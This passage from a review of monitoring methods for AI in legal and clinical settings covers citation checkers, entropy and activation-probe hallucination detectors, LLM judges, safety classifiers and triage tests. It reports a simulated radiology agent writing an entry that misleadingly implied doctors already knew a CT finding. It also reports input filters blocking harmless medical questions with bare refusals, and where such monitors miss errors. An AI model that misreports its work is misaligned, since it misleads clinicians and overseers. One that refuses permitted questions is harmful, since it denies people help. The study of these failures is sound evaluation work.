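A US case citation gives the location of a decision. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. A lookup program finds each citation in a brief and looks it up in a database. The free tool that Hicks describes, from the nonprofit Free Law Project, compares citations with more than 18 million on file and flags those it cannot find, so a real decision that is missing from the database causes a false alarm.

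The program should also compare the case name. In the ChatGPT experiment, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The address is real, but the case there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

| Error | Does a lookup catch it? | What else can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Yes | |
| The name and the address belong to different cases | Yes, if it compares names | |
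| The quotation is not in the decision | No | A text search of the decision |
| The cited page does not support the point | No | Reading the page |
| The decision does not support the point | No | Reading the decision |
| A later court overturned the decision | No | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |

According to UNC Law Library, one US state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", but a lookup can determine only whether they exist.

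Language models can take over some of the reading, but they make mistakes. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested fourteen model configurations on real citations, some of which Verma had altered. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations that pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions. They often missed these errors because the page dealt with the right topic without supporting the point. In court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the sound citations, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% and wrongly flagged 34.9%. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels in 84% to 88% of a small sample, so some of the apparent misses may be pages that did support the point.

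Access to legal databases helps models check citations. Liu and colleagues let GPT-5 search such databases while checking excerpts from briefs with planted errors. It found 84.4% of the errors, including 83.2% of the misrepresented decisions but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Judging from the published scores, about 41% of its flags were correct. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. Errors are rarer in ordinary briefs, so a smaller share of its flags would be correct there.

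A filing can also pass a mechanical check and still contain false statements. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The opposing lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A search for misquotations would find none in the corrected version.

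### Turning text into facts

Rules work well for checking legal citations because citations have a fixed format. Most medical text doesn't, so a program or a language model has to extract the facts before any rule can be applied, and any mistakes it makes carry over into the check.

In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned lung cancer treatment guidelines into a program that picks the guideline scenario for a patient, such as a particular stage of the disease. When a language model read the patient's record and filled in a fixed set of values for the program, the program's choice matched the clinicians' treatment plans in 67.0% of cases. With the same rules, agreement fell to 24.7% when the program instead received a free-text profile and the model's own estimate of the cancer stage.

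The language model in this experiment was small, and a stronger one would probably extract the facts better. The rules did help. When both were given the same patient facts and the correct stage, the program matched the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases, while the model applying the guideline on its own matched them in 59.5% with the best prompt.

Simple keyword matching also causes errors. Kekatos and colleagues' software searched for "ack" as a sign of approval and found it in the names of unrelated tools for Slack, a messaging service. It also misclassified some read-only functions as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection of successful attacks across all tasks from 61.6% to 70.1%.

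### False statements that break no rule

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested rules on six models acting as agents in a simulated radiology department. The agents recorded findings and follow-up plans for 48 invented cases, most of which also had a version with a misleading document from outside the department. Before each entry, 11 rules checked, among other things, whether the cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right examination.

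In one case, a CT scan showed a blood clot in the lungs, but nobody had told the treating doctors yet. An agent wrote in the CT entry that staff had communicated a different finding, from the previous day's chest X-ray, which could have led a reader to think the doctors already knew about the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the report it cited was from another examination.

Overall, the rules made little difference. The share of runs that ended with a high-severity error was 19.4% without them and 16.7% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 6.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5, so the rules alone may have had no effect. Adding a language model as a second checker lowered the share to 13.2%. Only 71 of the 196 blocks by the rules (36%) stopped a real error. Half of the unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejected any claim about a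 task's status if the researchers had not defined a check for it.

The rules mostly checked where a statement came from. In another case, a letter from outside the department placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side. A rule can confirm that such a letter exists and concerns the right patient, but not that it is correct. Eminovic and colleagues suggest flagging statements that conflict with another source, which would help here because the department's own report gave the correct side.

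Lu and colleagues recommend rules only where the decision procedure is already written down and people can name and check the facts it uses. Much of clinical judgement can't be written as rules. For example, whether an 84-year-old who has fallen three times this year should keep taking apixaban depends on the risks of stroke and bleeding and on what the patient wants, and two good doctors may disagree.

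## Estimating uncertainty and using a second model as judge

Some questions, such as whether an 84-year-old who keeps falling should stay on apixaban, can't be settled by the patient's record or a written rule. The same is true of many questions that patients ask chatbots. A monitor can still estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, either from signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote it or by having a second model assess the answer.

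### Token probabilities

Before a language model writes each word or word fragment, called a *token*, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A monitor can read the probability of the token that the model picked, or it can measure how widely the model spread its probability over the alternatives. The usual measure of spread is *entropy*:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The sum runs over every possible next token x. The entropy is zero when one token has a probability of 1, and it grows as more tokens become plausible.

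These probabilities describe which word is likely to come next, and a false sentence can consist entirely of likely words. After "apixaban 5", the next token is almost certainly "mg", whether or not 5 is the right dose. A model may also look uncertain because it splits its probability between "twice a day" and "twice daily", which mean the same thing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) warns that token probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, point out that next-word probability is not pre-test probability, a doctor's estimate of how likely a disease is before any test.

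When a model shows uncertainty, it often does so at only a few tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that entropy was near zero at most tokens and spiked sharply at the few where the model commits to an answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, in 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs, the model had given the correct concept a probability of at least 20% at the point where it committed to its answer.

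After a language model makes a guess, it continues as if the guess were true, so its uncertainty drops. If it invents a clinical trial, for example, its uncertainty may spike at the trial's name but stay low for the invented dose and results. Chakrabarti (2026) found in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that entropy in Qwen3 models rose at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token. Averaging entropy over the whole answer would therefore hide much of the warning.

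*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes two more problems. An honest "I don't know" has the same low entropy as a confident correct answer, so the monitor can't distinguish them. On requests for citations, wrong answers had lower entropy than correct ones, and only an external lookup could check the citations.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the wording problem by comparing whole answers. Their target was *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the model may give a different one if asked again. The method has three steps:

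1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
2. **Group.** A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. **Compute.** The program calculates the entropy over the groups.

In the simplest version, which needs only the text of the answers, the formula is:

SE = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C)

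Here p(C) is the share of the answers that fall in group C. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Asked what it targets, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that of ten sampled answers, seven name G12C, two name G12D and one names a different protein. Then:

SE = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16

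Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give log₂ 10, or about 3.32. The 1.16 is a score for the question, so it is the same whether the patient sees one of the seven correct answers or one of the three wrong ones.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording. For longer texts, a program first splits the text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer those questions afresh.

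Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, applied the method to 706 questions about medical images. They sampled 15 answers per question and rejected questions with an entropy above 0.3. They used base-10 logarithms, which give the sotorasib example an entropy of 0.35, just above the threshold. Entropy values depend on the base, so a hospital that adopts a published threshold also needs to use the same base.

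With the filter, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it answered only 334 of the 706 questions. The filter stopped about 77% of the wrong answers and 30% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1's answers varied less, and the same threshold stopped only about half of its wrong answers, so the threshold has to be set again for each model. (The paper's abstract puts GPT-4.1's accuracy after filtering at 63.8%, but the results for the two image collections together give 68.3%.)

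The filter helped least with the questions that matter most to a radiologist, those about what was abnormal in an image. GPT-4o got 13.6% of these 125 questions right. Only 11 passed the filter, and GPT-4o got 7 of those wrong. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably read images better.

Sampling is also expensive. Each question cost $0.72, of which $0.61 went to the 210 checks needed to compare every pair of 15 answers in both directions. Later work has tried to reduce this cost. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy more cheaply, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* predicts it from the model's internal state without sampling extra answers.

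### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If all ten samples name the same wrong protein, the entropy is zero and the answer looks as safe as a correct one. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data. In one of Wienholt and colleagues' cases, GPT-4o wrongly identified a scan as "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of zero.

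In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) measured how often this happens with Llama 3 8B, a small model. They had it answer each general-knowledge question ten times. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical. The share that semantic entropy misses must be higher, since answers can differ in wording and still repeat the same mistake.

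Li and colleagues then trained the model to phrase its answers in more varied ways. Correct answers kept their meaning across phrasings, while wrong ones changed meaning more often. On the same questions, AUROC rose from 0.705 to between 0.749 and 0.759. The gain is modest, and only those who can retrain the model can use this method.

Long answers add to the problem because one fabrication leads to others. In Chakrabarti's tests, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another than for the first in a run. These later fabrications were also almost four times as common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a different measure for cases where entropy fails, but any signal based only on the model's own uncertainty will have trouble detecting an error when that uncertainty is low.

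### Reading the model's internal activations

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the model is making something up. It learns from labelled errors, so it does not need the model's answers to vary.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes for names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. The simplest probe computes, for each token i:

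pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at one layer near the end of the model, w and b are weights that the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can flag a detail as soon as the model writes it.

To get training labels, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 look up each detail on the web. They tested the probes on several sets of questions, including HealthBench, a set of medical conversations not used in training. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B, with the threshold set so each method wrongly flagged 10% of the sound details.

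| Signal | Share of hallucinated details caught on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 26% |
| Simple probe | 65% |
| Probe with small added changes to the model | 71% |

Farquhar and colleagues had found the opposite. In their tests, semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on the model's internal state, and the classifier did worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. But their classifier classified each short answer as a whole, while Obeso and colleagues trained theirs token by token on thousands of long texts. Probes trained only on short answers also did clearly worse on long ones.

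Some of the probes' lead may come from learning Claude's mistakes, since Claude labelled both the training and the test data. In a separate check, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors that the researchers planted and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. When they made the model stop and say "I don't know" as soon as a token scored above the threshold, they could not meaningfully reduce hallucinations without losing about half of the correct answers. The probes are meant to detect made-up details, so they may miss a false link between real ones, such as a real drug recommended for the wrong disease. They are also not meant to detect contradictions with a source, such as the wrong apixaban dose.

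A probe can also try to predict harmful text before it appears. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) borrowed a technique from robotics for working out which states of a machine lead to a crash. Their monitor estimates from the activations whether the text is heading towards something harmful, and it can stop the model several tokens early. They tested it on offensive language, which is easier to define in this way than a dangerous dose because a classifier can recognise it from the words alone.

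### Verifier models and LLM judges

A *verifier* is a model trained to score whether an output, or one step of it, is correct. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares a verifier with token probabilities as signals for a monitor. The monitor checked step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems from Mistral 7B, a small model that solved only 26% of them. One version of the monitor used scores from a verifier trained on mathematical reasoning, and the other used the lowest token probability in each step. With a target false alarm rate near 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions using the verifier and about half using token probabilities.

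The experiment supports using a second model where a good one exists, but the 90% figure does not apply to medicine. Mathematics problems have definite answers, which makes it easier to train a verifier and to tell whether it was right. Medical advice often depends on facts about the patient that are missing from the text. The verifier's training also matters. In the same paper's tests on harmful content, a verifier trained on the same kind of data caught nearly all harmful outputs, while a general safety model used on a different collection of conversations caught fewer than 80%.

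A false alarm rate of 30% would also be hard to accept in a hospital. If 50 of 1,000 summaries were faulty, a monitor with these figures would flag about 45 of them and 285 sound ones. The weakness of token probabilities probably does carry over, since they also did poorly on HealthBench.

An LLM judge, unlike a verifier, needs no special training. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and a chatbot that answers questions about surgery. The judge received the patient's question, the answer, the type of operation and approved medical guidance. Two physicians had separately assessed each exchange and settled their disagreements, with a third physician's help when necessary.

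The judge flagged 322 of the 357 faulty answers (a sensitivity of 90.2%) and 50 of the 928 sound ones (a false alarm rate of 5.4%). About 87% of its alarms were correct, but more than a quarter of the chatbot's answers were faulty. If only 5% had been faulty, the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would have made about 47% of the alarms correct. The faulty answers also included incomplete ones and cases where the chatbot found nothing to say. These may be easier to spot than a subtle mistake about medication. The judge and the chatbot both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share some errors.

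Other judges have done much worse. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on German hospital texts. The judges caught between 13% and 90% of the clinical errors in letters that explained cancer treatment recommendations to patients. The same style of prompt, with added rules, produced both extremes, so the difference came mainly from the model.

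The weakest judge in that test was MedGemma, a medical model. *MedRECT* (2025), a test of error detection in medical texts, likewise found that the leading general reasoning models did better than medical ones. Pakull and colleagues also tried a version of their most sensitive judge that reasons at length before answering. Its alarms were more often correct, but it caught only 62% of the errors, compared with 90% for the original.

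When the judges compared two discharge summaries, swapping the order reversed between 17% and 34% of their verdicts. They tended to switch towards the model-written summary rather than the human-written one. This matters less for a monitor that checks one text at a time, but it could mislead a hospital that uses a judge to choose between systems.

Judges are also better at assessing an answer's accuracy than its completeness. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge with an ophthalmologist on answers about eye problems. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.788 on accuracy but only 0.436 on completeness. The ophthalmologist and a more junior doctor agreed less on completeness (0.572) than on accuracy (0.664), so completeness was harder for the doctors to assess too.

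The main attraction of LLM judges is speed. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of their use in healthcare, one judge assessed a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. Training can improve judges. *MedVAL* (2025) trained models, without physicians' labels, to check medical texts against their sources. Every model it tested improved when measured against 12 physicians' assessments of 840 texts.

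### Agreement among several models

A monitor can have several models do the same task and check whether they agree, instead of relying on one judge. The precedent comes from medical imaging. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor at Stanford for a commercial program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. They trained five models of different designs to do the same job, and for each scan the monitor counts how many agree with the commercial program.

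This requires no access to the program's internals, which vendors seldom provide. Nearly all earlier methods for estimating the uncertainty of AI medical devices in real time needed such access, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), which also reports that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration.

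Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 scans:

| | All five models agreed with the program | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The program was right | 1,479 | 848 |
| The program was wrong | 138 | 454 |

The program was wrong in about 9% of cases when all five agreed and in about 35% when at least one disagreed. An alarm at every disagreement would have caught 77% of the errors but also flagged 36% of the correct results.

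Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter conditions. The monitor advised caution only if the program reported a bleed and no more than two of the five models agreed, or if the program reported no bleed and none of them agreed. The benefit depended on how common bleeds were. Where 5% of patients had one, checking doubtful reports of a bleed improved accuracy far more than it added false alarms. For reports of no bleed, which were already 98% accurate, the false alarms outweighed the gain.

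In most of the 138 errors that the monitor missed completely, the bleed was very small or something else on the scan looked like blood. The same scans were difficult for all five models, even though they were trained separately. Checking whether models agree can therefore miss repeated errors, much as repeated sampling can, though different models are less likely to repeat an error than one model sampled ten times.

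Applying the method to language models takes an extra step because their outputs can partly agree, unlike reports that say only "bleed" or "no bleed." Two discharge summaries, for example, can give the same diagnosis but different doses. A monitor would have to compare them claim by claim, and a mistake in that comparison could hide a disagreement or flag one that doesn't exist.

### Cost, delay and access

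| Signal | Access needed | Extra work per output | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities | Almost none | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy | Permission to ask the same question repeatedly | 10 to 15 more answers and many comparisons; $0.72 per question in the radiology test | About 6 seconds in the radiology test, with steps run in parallel |
| Activation probe | The model's activations, and labelled examples for training | Almost none | Almost none |
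| Verifier | The question and the text | A second model scores every step | One model run per step |
| LLM judge | The text, and preferably a reference to check it against | At least one call to another model | 22 seconds for a record summary in one study |
| Several models | The original input, and labelled examples if the models need training | Every model repeats the task | Little, if the models run in parallel |

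A hospital that uses a closed commercial model may be unable to read the model's probabilities or activations. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests running the finished answer through a separate open-weight model and measuring that model's entropy instead. A probe attached to a second model can also check the answer. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when a probe attached to one model was used on text written by another. But the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller model lacked the information needed to detect the errors. A hospital that checks a leading commercial model with a small open one will probably have the same problem.

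A monitor can save money by running a cheap signal on every output and calling an expensive judge only on outputs that the signal flags. The judge can dismiss false alarms, but it cannot catch errors that the signal missed. If token probabilities catch half of the wrong answers, as in the mathematics test, the combined system can catch at most half, however good the judge is.

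## Detecting emergencies and suicide risk in conversations

The signals described so far help judge whether an answer is correct. To catch a missed emergency, such as the message about a tight chest that the model answered with heartburn tips, a monitor has to assess how urgent the person's message is. It usually relies on a *safety classifier*, a model that sorts text into risk categories such as "routine" and "emergency", each of which triggers its own response.

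### Risk categories and what they trigger

A classifier can learn its categories from examples that people have labelled. Included Health's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* describes one that the company trained on 200 past patient chats. The classifier labels each question to a GPT-4-based assistant as standard, high-risk or emergency, so that staff can take over the riskier ones. The company piloted the assistant with half of its patients from June to August 2025.

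The company reports that the classifier sorted and routed 80% of queries correctly. It did not trigger the guardrail in 1.7% of high-risk cases, although the company says the assistant still gave those patients accurate guidance and directed them to care. If that figure is accurate, the classifier's sensitivity for high-risk cases was about 98%. The company reports neither a false alarm rate nor the number of high-risk cases. Because the classifier missed so few high-risk cases, most of its errors on the remaining 20% of queries were probably of other kinds, such as sending routine questions to staff.

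A classifier can score a user's message, which lets the software act before the model answers. It can also score the model's reply, to show whether the model offered help, or the whole conversation, which gives the most context. The table compares Included Health's assistant with Ash, Sona and an optional ChatGPT feature. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes Ash, a mental health chatbot. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes Sona, another mental health chatbot, and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the ChatGPT feature.

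| System | What the classifier reads | What an alarm triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Included Health's assistant | The patient's query | Handover to staff |
| Ash | The user's messages as they arrive | A banner with crisis lines, and closer monitoring of up to five further turns |
| Sona | The whole transcript, after the chat ends | An alert to clinicians, who phone the user |
| ChatGPT with Trusted Contact | The user's conversations | A notice to the user, then human review, then possibly a message to someone the user has chosen |

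### General filters on dangerous medical questions

Many developers use a ready-made safety classifier as an *input filter*, which checks a question before it reaches the model. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters on 1,100 harmful medical questions, on topics including covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and suicide. About 40% of the questions were disguised as professional material, such as a toxicology report. They also tested the filters on 1,000 harmless questions from medical licensing exams.

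| Filter | Harmful questions blocked (sensitivity) | Harmless questions blocked (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its counts of blocked questions give a sensitivity of 96.6% for Granite Guardian and 94.9% for ShieldGemma, and its appendix puts ShieldGemma's false alarm rate at only 1.3%. The gap between OpenAI's filter and the other three is large whichever figures are used.

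When a filter blocks a question, the user gets a standard refusal. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that already handled most of the harmful questions safely. Adding Llama Guard reduced unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the score for safe helpfulness, which rewards useful guidance without harmful details, fell from 96.2% to 1.3%. The score fell because a standard refusal gets zero, but the loss still matters to users, since someone who asks about overdoses may be in danger. The model could refuse to give a lethal dose and still tell the person where to get help, while the filter's refusal gave no clinical guidance, not even a helpline number.

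OpenAI's filter did worse with this model. It blocked nearly half of the questions and halved the helpfulness score, yet unsafe answers stayed at 1.6%, so it was mostly blocking questions the model would have handled safely. Filters help more when the model itself is unsafe. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of the questions without a filter and to 0.1% with Llama Guard.

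### Filters built for mental health crises

General filters look for requests that break a policy, so they can miss a person in crisis who doesn't request anything. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the health company Verily built to detect these crises. The filter is a language model with a specialised prompt. It first decides whether a message shows a crisis, then names the type, such as suicide, psychosis or abuse. Most of the researchers work for Verily.

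One test of a crisis-detection filter used 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, which two clinicians had labelled. The filter caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. OpenAI's moderation model caught 41.9% and wrongly flagged 0.1%.

The Verily test was fairly easy because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright, and the harmless ones dealt with matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results. On 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset, Verily's filter still caught 98.2% of the crises, but its false alarm rate rose to 14.1%. If 2% of messages were crises, about 72% of its alarms would be correct at the false alarm rate from the Verily test, but only about 12% at the rate from the NVIDIA messages. OpenAI's model caught 88.2% of the crises in the NVIDIA messages, more than twice its share in the Verily test, so a filter's sensitivity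 on one dataset is a poor guide to its sensitivity on another.

Smaller projects report lower figures. According to *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations*, one health chatbot's detector caught 83% of 104 crisis messages and wrongly flagged about 3% of 74 other messages.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compares rules that clinicians wrote for mental health chatbots with an LLM judge. The rate of false crisis alarms was 48.1% for the rules and 28.4% for the judge. But the judge also flagged 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, as needing one. When asked only to report whether a resource was present, the same model found one in 54 of those 55 replies. Developers may therefore get better results if they ask the model for specific facts and use a rule to make the judgment, as long as the rule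 does not raise too many alarms.

### An audit of real conversations

Real conversations lack the labels that simulated messages come with, so someone has to search them for missed cases. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the developer of the chatbot Ash, searched 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025. In Ash's classifier, a fast model flags anything possibly relevant, and a slower language model then removes false alarms. The classifier works separately from the chatbot, which can also recognise risk and give out crisis lines.

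An LLM judge flagged 800 conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, of which the classifier had caught 456. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of those, the chatbot had given crisis resources itself, and the remaining three involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts.

The classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases among the flagged conversations (456 of 536), assuming all 456 of its alarms were correct. The chatbot made up for most of the misses, which is a good argument for two separate layers. The published failure rate of 0.38% is harder to defend because it divides the three failures by all 800 flagged conversations, including 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. The researchers acknowledge that there may have been more failures, since nobody reviewed the conversations that the judge had passed. They give no false alarm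 rate for the classifier.

### Risk that builds over many messages

A user might tell a chatbot that everyone would be better off without them and, forty messages later, ask how to find a new home for a dog by Friday. A classifier given only the later message would treat it as an ordinary question about pets. The warning sign is the combination of hopelessness and giving away something precious, and no single message contains both.

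Similarly, one user of Ash explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how strong the urge was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages because they did not mention self-harm. The chatbot recognised the code and gave the user crisis resources.

A long conversation can also weaken the chatbot's safeguards. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this problem in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later remedy for risk that shows up across several conversations. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats.

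In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. With GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% when the risk emerged over several conversations. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained errors. These errors could affect how ChatGPT responds to the user in later chats.

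Sona's classifier avoids missing context by reading the entire transcript and summaries of up to five earlier conversations. The summaries can help it interpret the current chat but cannot trigger an alarm by themselves. The classifier runs only after the chat has ended, so it cannot change what the chatbot says. During the chat, Sona relies on instructions for the chatbot to ask directly about safety when several indirect warning signs occur together.

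Language models can also judge how a chatbot handled a whole conversation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns on, among other things, whether the chatbot noticed signs of suicide risk, asked about them and guided the user to human help. The clinicians' chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.77, while an LLM judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. As with VeriFact, comparing the judge with a consensus favours the judge. The clinicians also gave mixed ratings of how realistic the simulated users were, so the judge may do worse on conversations with real people.

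### Does the crisis message appear?

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The post explains that catching a useful share of such rare cases means accepting some false alarms, but it doesn't report the detectors' sensitivity or false alarm rate. It reports that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult suicide and self-harm conversations, up from 77%. That figure measures the model's replies, not how many at-risk users the detectors find.

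In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) independently tested OpenAI's consumer health tool in January 2026. They wrote two versions of each of seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, one with medical findings such as lab results and one without. They also varied details such as the patient's race and sex, for a total of 224 responses. A banner with the US crisis line should have appeared when someone was at risk, but it appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions.

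In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought about taking an overdose of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal blood test results, even though such results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the banner appeared less reliably for the more severe cases. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports the banner in 16 of 96 responses to people with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 responses to those without a method. Within each group, all the banners came from a single scenario. The counts show that the banner was unreliable, but seven scenarios are too few to establish a link with severity.

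### Medical emergencies and the problem of categories

The same study tested *triage*, the decision about how soon a person needs care. ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). But these emergencies came from only two scenarios, and an asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it never recommended waiting. It seems to have had trouble with emergencies that were still developing, since it reassured the asthma patient by pointing out that they could still speak in full sentences.

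The test also required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters without asking questions first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergencies to six other models in different formats. With the original prompt, the models recommended less urgent care than required in 17% of the cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases as patients might describe them and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When they kept the rewritten cases but required a letter, it was 21%.

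Every apparent error in the free-form answers was advice to get care the same day, which the scale counted as "within 24–48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not show that it recognizes emergencies reliably. They do show that the designers of any monitor that sorts replies into categories have to decide whether "see a doctor today" counts as a missed emergency.

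For psychiatric cases, by contrast, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and that 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. When a case needed assessment within a week, they chose that level only 19.6% of the time. A service that used these verdicts as alarms would catch most emergencies but send many people to urgent care unnecessarily.

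The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 misses, so a monitor could not have used stated confidence to find them. The chatbots often noticed that the person was deteriorating but chose a lower level of urgency because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. Each message contained every fact needed for the decision, but real users seldom provide them all.

Newer models still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested models on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Each percentage is based on only 50 responses.

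Recognising a crisis is only part of responding to it. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that three chatbots, each tested on 30 cases, gave a complete crisis response in 40%, 27% and 13% of them. A monitor that checks only whether a reply mentions the crisis would fail to catch replies that leave out important steps.

### From an alarm to human help

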